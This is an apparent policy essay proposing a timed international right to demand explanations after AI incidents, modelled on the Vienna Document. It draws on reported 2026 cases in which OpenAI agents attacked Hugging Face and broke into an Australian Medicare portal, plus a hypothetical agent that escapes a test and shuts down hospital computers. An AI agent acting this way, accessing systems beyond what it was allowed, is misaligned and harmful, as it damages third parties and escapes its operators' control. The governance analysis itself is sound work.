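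Specialists were still guessing at the details after the summit. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggested that an AI agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country could trigger a notification. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the trigger to be serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson thought that anything affecting the control of nuclear weapons should quickly reach both leaders. Had the Hugging Face attack crossed between the two countries, it would probably have met Triolo's test but not Chan's.

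Triolo also pointed out that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then need a common threshold. China has had reporting duties for some time, while in the United States the duties written specifically for AI developers come from the states. California may pass reports on to the federal government but does not have to, so federal officials could receive a call from Beijing about an American model and know less than California officials do.

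Such a line also doesn't oblige either government to answer. In February 2023, after American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, according to the Pentagon. The channel may still be worth having, because two governments that both want to avoid a crisis would use it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told a panel that the summit's limited results may be close to the most the relationship can bear. If he is right, the two governments are unlikely to agree soon to a duty to reply within a fixed time.

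### The arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Runs between | Deadline | Content | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Company and the authority where the incident happened | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread infringement | The incident, then an investigation and corrective action | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
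| EU AI Act, Article 55 (most capable general-purpose models) | Company and AI Office | "Without undue delay" | The incident and possible corrective measures | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU code of practice | Company that has signed and AI Office | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, by type of harm | Dates, harm, chain of events, response, root cause | No separate penalty, but Article 55 still applies |
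| Commission request, Article 91 | Commission and company | Set in each request | Whatever the request specifies | Fine, evaluation of the model, restrictions |
| California | Company and state | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | Date, reasons, short description, internal use | Penalty of up to $1 million |
| New York, from January 2027 | Company and state | 72 hours | Similar to California's | Penalty of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
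| OSCE cyber measures | Governments | None | Not specified | Nothing |
| US–China channel | Governments | None announced | None announced | Nothing announced |
| Vienna Document, paragraph 16 | Governments | 48 hours | Answers to the questions and an explanation | Two meetings |

Suppose an American company's agent escapes from a test and shuts down the computers at a hospital in Japan, injuring a patient, and the company learns of this at noon on a Tuesday. If more patients are in imminent danger, California's law gives the company until noon on Wednesday to tell an appropriate authority. Once New York's law is in force, a report would be due there by Friday if the company recognises the incident at once. The AI Office could also expect a report by Sunday if the company has signed the code and European law applies, though it is open to argument whether that law covers an incident in Japan.

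No rule in the table requires anyone to tell the Japanese government. Japan could ask the United States and, as an ally, would probably get some answer, but the United States would have no obligation to reply or to meet a deadline.

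## A right to a timely explanation applied to AI crises

Japan could count on a timely explanation of the hospital shutdown only if it had a query right, an agreed right to ask another party a question and get an answer by a fixed deadline. Paragraph 16 of the Vienna Document grants a query right for troop movements. Several authors have looked to confidence-building measures for ways to handle AI, but the most detailed proposal builds on a different paragraph.

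### Earlier proposals

*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reports on a workshop that OpenAI held with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California. Participants suggested crisis hotlines, shared incident reports, published documents on each model's limits and test results, marks that identify AI-generated content, joint tests and crisis simulations, and shared safety data.

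A hotline comes closest to a right to demand an explanation, because one government could use it to ask another who or what had caused a military escalation. The proceedings acknowledge that the other side may refuse the call, as China's military did in February 2023, but they propose neither a duty to answer nor a deadline. The contributors, who included staff of OpenAI and Hugging Face, did not settle which behaviour counts as an incident or how others could trust a report. They also left out cyber risks, which they thought deserved a separate forum. Leaving them out was reasonable in 2023, but the incidents at Hugging Face and in Australia three years later were both computer break-ins.

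Other authors looked to the OSCE in particular. A contribution on emerging technologies published by the OSCE argued that the organisation had better tools than other international organisations for reducing uncertainty about military AI. In January 2022, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *Commitment to Control Weaponised Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proposed a political declaration on keeping the use of force under human control. A memo for the Atlantic Council (2022) that month was more pessimistic, arguing that states lacked the political will to use the OSCE and that AI was harder to count and monitor than missiles. Within weeks, Russia's refusal to explain its troop activity supported the first point.

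The fullest proposal is *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* by Miotto (2025), who works at the OSCE's Conflict Prevention Centre. He argues that states should borrow from the Vienna Document to make military uses of AI more predictable. He wants them to do so voluntarily because he does not expect them to amend the document soon.

Miotto thinks governments are unlikely to let others inspect their AI software, since this could expose its weaknesses, and he doubts there are reliable methods for testing it. Governments may be more willing to discuss the equipment that carries the software. He argues that if a state flies drones with autonomous navigation along a border, its neighbour may care more about why the drones are there than about how well they navigate.

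Paragraph 16 was written for that kind of question, but Miotto builds on paragraph 17, which deals with hazardous incidents. If a drone's navigation failed and it strayed over the border, the neighbour might take this for a hostile act. The state that owns the drone should then explain without being asked, through its contact point for incidents. Miotto also wants states to discuss such incidents at the yearly meeting where they assess how they are carrying out the document, and to share the details through a system like the OSCE Communications Network. Under Miotto's proposals, states would also include AI in their yearly information on defence planning and show one another new weapons that use it.

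Paragraph 17 suits malfunctions well, and a government may find it less insulting than a request about unusual activity. But it sets no deadline in hours, so a state could leave a stray drone unexplained for a week without clearly breaching anything. Miotto also limits himself to AI in the types of weapon that the Vienna Document covers, which excludes warships, nuclear command systems and the agents that companies run. A right to query the incidents of 2026 would have to cover more systems.

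### What would trigger a question

Few of the tests in paragraph 16 apply to AI systems. An AI system has no normal peacetime location, and governments do not exchange yearly data on what it usually does. The nearest equivalent to activity outside that location would be a system acting outside the computers its operator has allowed it to use, but only the operator knows those limits. A workable trigger would have to be something the requesting State can observe, such as an intrusion into computers on its territory that it has some reason to think an AI system carried out.

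As under the Vienna Document, the requesting State should decide for itself whether its concern justifies a request, because it will often be asking in order to find out whether an AI system was involved. The request should still give the time, place and observed effect as far as possible, so that the other State knows what to look for.

A harder question is whether a state must itself be affected before it can demand an explanation. Paragraph 16 does not require this, so Canada could ask Russia about troops near Ukraine. Copying that rule for AI seems right. OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American companies, so under a narrower rule other governments might have had no right to ask about July's attack, even though people all over the world use the models and datasets Hugging Face hosts.

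A government might also want to ask about a model that a rival is still training. A query right would probably have to exclude such questions, just as paragraph 16 excludes a unit that prepares for war inside its own barracks. If the model had not yet affected anything outside the lab, the question would amount to a demand for a competitor's secrets, and few governments would agree to answer it. The exclusion would have a considerable drawback, since a dangerous model might give no outward sign until it was too late to ask.

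### Who answers when a company runs the system

Paragraph 16 assumes that the government being asked commands the forces. With AI, the government may know less than the company developing it. The 2023 workshop noted that officials who don't know what capabilities exist in their own country may struggle to reassure their foreign counterparts.

A worried government could ask the company directly. Australia did roughly this in September 2026, when its signals intelligence agency contacted OpenAI's local team. Asking directly is quick, but a company has no duty to answer a foreign government unless that government's law creates one, and it might tell one government more than another.

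It would be better to send the question to both the company and the government of the country where it has its headquarters at the same time. The company would draft the answer, and the government would send it and be responsible if it were late or empty. The government would need legal power to make the company answer. The European Commission has this power over developers of general-purpose models, but the United States would need a new law before it could safely promise answers.

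Suppose a Brazilian firm runs an AI agent on an American company's model, and the agent damages a bank in Portugal. Brazil should answer because the Brazilian firm set the task, but the American company may hold records that the firm lacks. Portugal should therefore write to both governments, as a careful neighbour would if one country's army were exercising on another's territory. If the firm had downloaded a model with public weights, the developer might have no records, and Portugal would first have to find out who was running the model.

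### What the reply should contain, and by when

The Vienna Document leaves the contents of a reply open, and governments have used this to say very little. What a victim needs to know probably varies less between AI incidents than between troop movements, so a short fixed list of what a reply must cover is practical.

| Question | Nearest equivalent for troops | Whether the requesting State can check the answer |
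|---|---|---|
| Whose system was it, and who was running it? | Units and command | Partly |
| When did it start and stop? | Dates of the activity | Mostly, from its own records |
| What did it reach, copy or change? | Location | Mostly, from its own records |
| Did anyone instruct it to do this? | Purpose | No |
| Is it still running, and what will prevent a repeat? | Date of return | Only by waiting |

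The fourth question matters most in a crisis between states, because a government will respond very differently to an accident than to an action someone ordered. None of the five questions is about how the model works, which is what a company would be most reluctant to disclose.

Stopping an AI system can't wait 48 hours, but explaining what it did takes longer than that. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said AI had cut the time between detecting a security flaw and exploiting it from about two and a half years to about ten hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. After the attack on Hugging Face ended, OpenAI needed a week to find out that its own agents were probably responsible.

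The reply could therefore come in stages. Within six hours, the contact point would confirm receipt and say whether the company has found and stopped any system involved. The company would also have to keep all its records from that moment. The answers to the five questions would be due at 48 hours and a full account at 15 days, the longest limit in the European and Californian reporting rules. OpenAI appears to consider a similar period manageable. In September an Australian official cited news reports that OpenAI would disclose incidents within six business days if they were ready and within twelve if they needed a minor investigation (Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*).

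In its 48-hour reply, the responding State should be allowed to answer "not yet known" to a question if it says what the company has searched and when the search should be finished. A company, unlike a general staff, may not know where its AI agents have been. The State should also have to correct any answer within 48 hours of learning that it was wrong.

### Who convenes a meeting

The OSCE is poorly suited to run this procedure, because China is not a member and Russia no longer applies the Vienna Document. The workshop participants discussed a multilateral body modelled on the national teams that respond to computer emergencies. They also compared such a body to the International Atomic Energy Agency, a comparison the proceedings call potentially problematic. Any such body would need money and enough staff to handle the reports.

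A chair that rotates among the states that join would be cheaper and could start sooner. The rules would need to provide a deputy for cases that involve the chair's own country, which paragraph 16 does not do. They should also restore the 1990 undertaking that the states involved will be represented at the meeting, and extend it to the company's technical staff. The chair should write the report without anyone's consent, as the chair does after a consultation meeting under the Vienna Document.

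One meeting is probably enough, since the Vienna sequence can take six days and the attack on Hugging Face lasted three days. Every member state should receive the request and the reply, but details of a security flaw should go only to the victim until its engineers have fixed the flaw, because other attackers could use them.

### How to check the answer

The victim of a computer break-in has evidence that a state worried about a neighbour's military activity lacks, because the victim's own computers record much of what happened. Information Age reports that after OpenAI notified Services Australia, which runs the Medicare health insurance scheme, the agency's security staff checked their logs to see whether the AI agent had done more than OpenAI had admitted.

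Such logs do not show who instructed the agent, whether it also entered other organisations, or whether the operator has stopped it. To check the operator's answers on these points, someone has to see its records. Miotto's doubts about software inspection apply only partly here, because an inspector could read a run's instructions and dates without examining the model. An independent evaluator who already has access to the company could do this fastest. Australia plans a regulator that can evaluate models independently, according to HeadTopics, though its powers would hardly extend to a foreign company's internal tests or a foreign army's drones.

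Shoker and colleagues warn that adversaries may have reasons to exaggerate or under-report what their models can do. The same would apply to incidents. No government is likely to open its intelligence services' records to a rival's inspectors.

### The attack on Hugging Face

According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, its agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that they were probably responsible. Hugging Face had disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

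A right to an answer within 48 hours could not have prevented this attack. Unless Hugging Face had privately alerted a government, no government could have asked before the 16th, three days after the attack ended. A government asking then would probably not have known which company to name, so it would have had to ask every government with a leading AI developer whether one of that country's companies was involved.

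Replies would have been due on 18 July. An honest American reply that day would have been "not yet known" or, worse, a mistaken no. OpenAI didn't know the answer until the 20th, so a shorter deadline alone couldn't have produced an informative reply sooner. If nothing else had changed, the question would have brought the explanation forward by a day, from the 21st to the 20th. If it had made OpenAI search its records sooner, the explanation might have come three days earlier.

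Saving three days matters little when both companies are American and on speaking terms. It could matter much more if the victim were a Chinese hospital or a Russian ministry, because its government might spend those days deciding how to respond to what it believed was an American operation.

### The Medicare portal

The Australian case shows more plainly the limits of asking for an explanation. An OpenAI agent researching public medical spending got into a Medicare statistics portal on 18 June (early on 19 June in Canberra) and obtained public and non-public files. OpenAI told the government in September that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. Information Age reconstructed the dates from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government tabled in parliament in November.

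| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw and take the portal offline | 88 |
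| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister's announcement makes the news | 97 |

A query right modelled on paragraph 16 would have changed nothing for the first 83 days, because nobody in Australia had noticed anything to ask about. Even if Australia had asked in the first 54 days, the right might not have helped, because OpenAI found the incident only through a later review of what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

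A query right would have helped a little after the email. If Services Australia had sent its questions when its staff read the email, at 2.12 p.m. on Friday 11 September, the answers would have been due on Sunday afternoon. Instead, the signals agency contacted OpenAI on the 16th, and officials arranged a call with OpenAI's security team in San Francisco for the 22nd, though the two sides talked on the 19th. But OpenAI had offered a briefing in its first email, so Australia caused much of this delay itself.

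A duty to volunteer information would have made far more difference, which supports Miotto's choice of paragraph 17. If OpenAI had had to notify Australia within 48 hours of recording the incident, the government would have known by 14 August, 27 days sooner. A good agreement would take the duty to volunteer information from paragraph 17 and the deadline and the meeting from paragraph 16.

States could also agree to answer a standing question every month, even if no one had noticed anything: has any AI system run by your companies entered computers in another member state without permission? OpenAI could honestly have answered no in July, but in September it would have had to answer yes, about a week before it sent its email. A week is a small gain, but knowing it would have to answer every month might also have persuaded the company to search its records earlier. Australia did have an informal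 opportunity to ask. Its deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the government learned of the breach, according to HeadTopics. It is not public whether Altman knew of the breach by then.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told Altman that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and had notified the government in an unacceptable way, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. On 10 November he accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reported that companies would have to report immediately when their models go rogue, but the recommendation quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) is only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound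 AI safety reporting". Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) says the planned regulator will be able to impose significant penalties. These measures concern what companies must tell Australia and would not entitle Australia to an answer from Washington.

### What a query right would add

The easiest benefit to obtain is a named contact. OpenAI's email waited almost 36 hours in an inbox that staff checked once a day, and the prime minister's office learned of it after nine days. Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, said that reports must be timely, complete and sent to the right address, and that OpenAI's was none of these, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*. He is right about the address, but a company can use the right one only if the government has published it. A network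 of contact points like the OSCE's, staffed day and night, would have prevented the first delay and perhaps shortened the second.

Companies would also have to prepare. A company that may have 48 hours to say whether its AI agents entered a certain hospital's systems needs records it can search by target and someone who can approve a reply on a Sunday. This preparation may be the largest benefit, because companies would have to do it even if nobody ever sent a question.

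A public record of refusals would be useful only if innocent parties nearly always answered, as the calculation about troops showed. This seems achievable for companies. OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament in October that they would welcome a duty to report break-ins by their agents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. Such statements are easy to make before anyone has drafted the law, but a company that had made one would find it awkward to explain its silence.

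Victims may not want a public record either. In September, Services Australia's head of information security wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing about the breach without mutual consent. Governments that dislike admitting to breaches might ask fewer questions if every other member received a copy. Sharing copies still seems better, because a private answer would not deter a company from telling different governments different things.

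### Objections

A right to demand an explanation is meant to prevent an AI incident from causing a second crisis between the states concerned. Governments respond to an attack over days, so an explanation can still influence what they do next. The most obvious objection is speed, since an AI system can do its damage before a duty officer has opened the request. No procedure between governments can stop it in time, so engineers have to contain it.

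Attribution is a more serious problem, because the victim may not know whom to ask. Hackers already route their attacks through other countries, and a state that uses AI for espionage will deny it. But a government does not need proof to ask a question, so it can ask several others at once without accusing any of them. Each truthful denial narrows the search, and the duty to correct answers matters because a mistaken denial misleads the state that asked.

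Companies and armies will object that answering reveals secrets. A company can answer the five questions above without describing its model, and the workshop suggested anonymised data and trusted third parties for more sensitive matters. The objection remains strong for intelligence services, which would probably insist on an exemption that a government could then use to hide an awkward incident. A company may also fear that an honest answer will be used against it in court. Australia is expected to give some protection from penalties to companies that report in time, and a query right could include similar protection.

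False alarms could overwhelm the procedure. The Australian Signals Directorate issued more than 4,400 warnings of potentially malicious activity in a year, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat*, though people rather than AI agents were presumably behind most of it. If one warning in a hundred led to a question, Australia alone would send 44 a year, while states have used paragraph 16 in barely a dozen known episodes since 1991. Requiring an observed effect would exclude mere probing, and a cap on questions, like the quota on inspections, could limit the rest. A few dozen questions a year seem manageable for companies of this size, though a small country's foreign ministry might struggle.

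A responding State could also send a bare denial, as Russia did. The fixed list of questions makes this harder, since a one-sentence reply would visibly leave four or five of them unanswered. The victim can use its logs to expose a false account of what the system did, but not a lie about who ordered it. A government that disguised a deliberate attack as a runaway test could answer every question on time, and its victim might accept the explanation. The attacks by OpenAI's agents have made that excuse more believable than it was a year ago.
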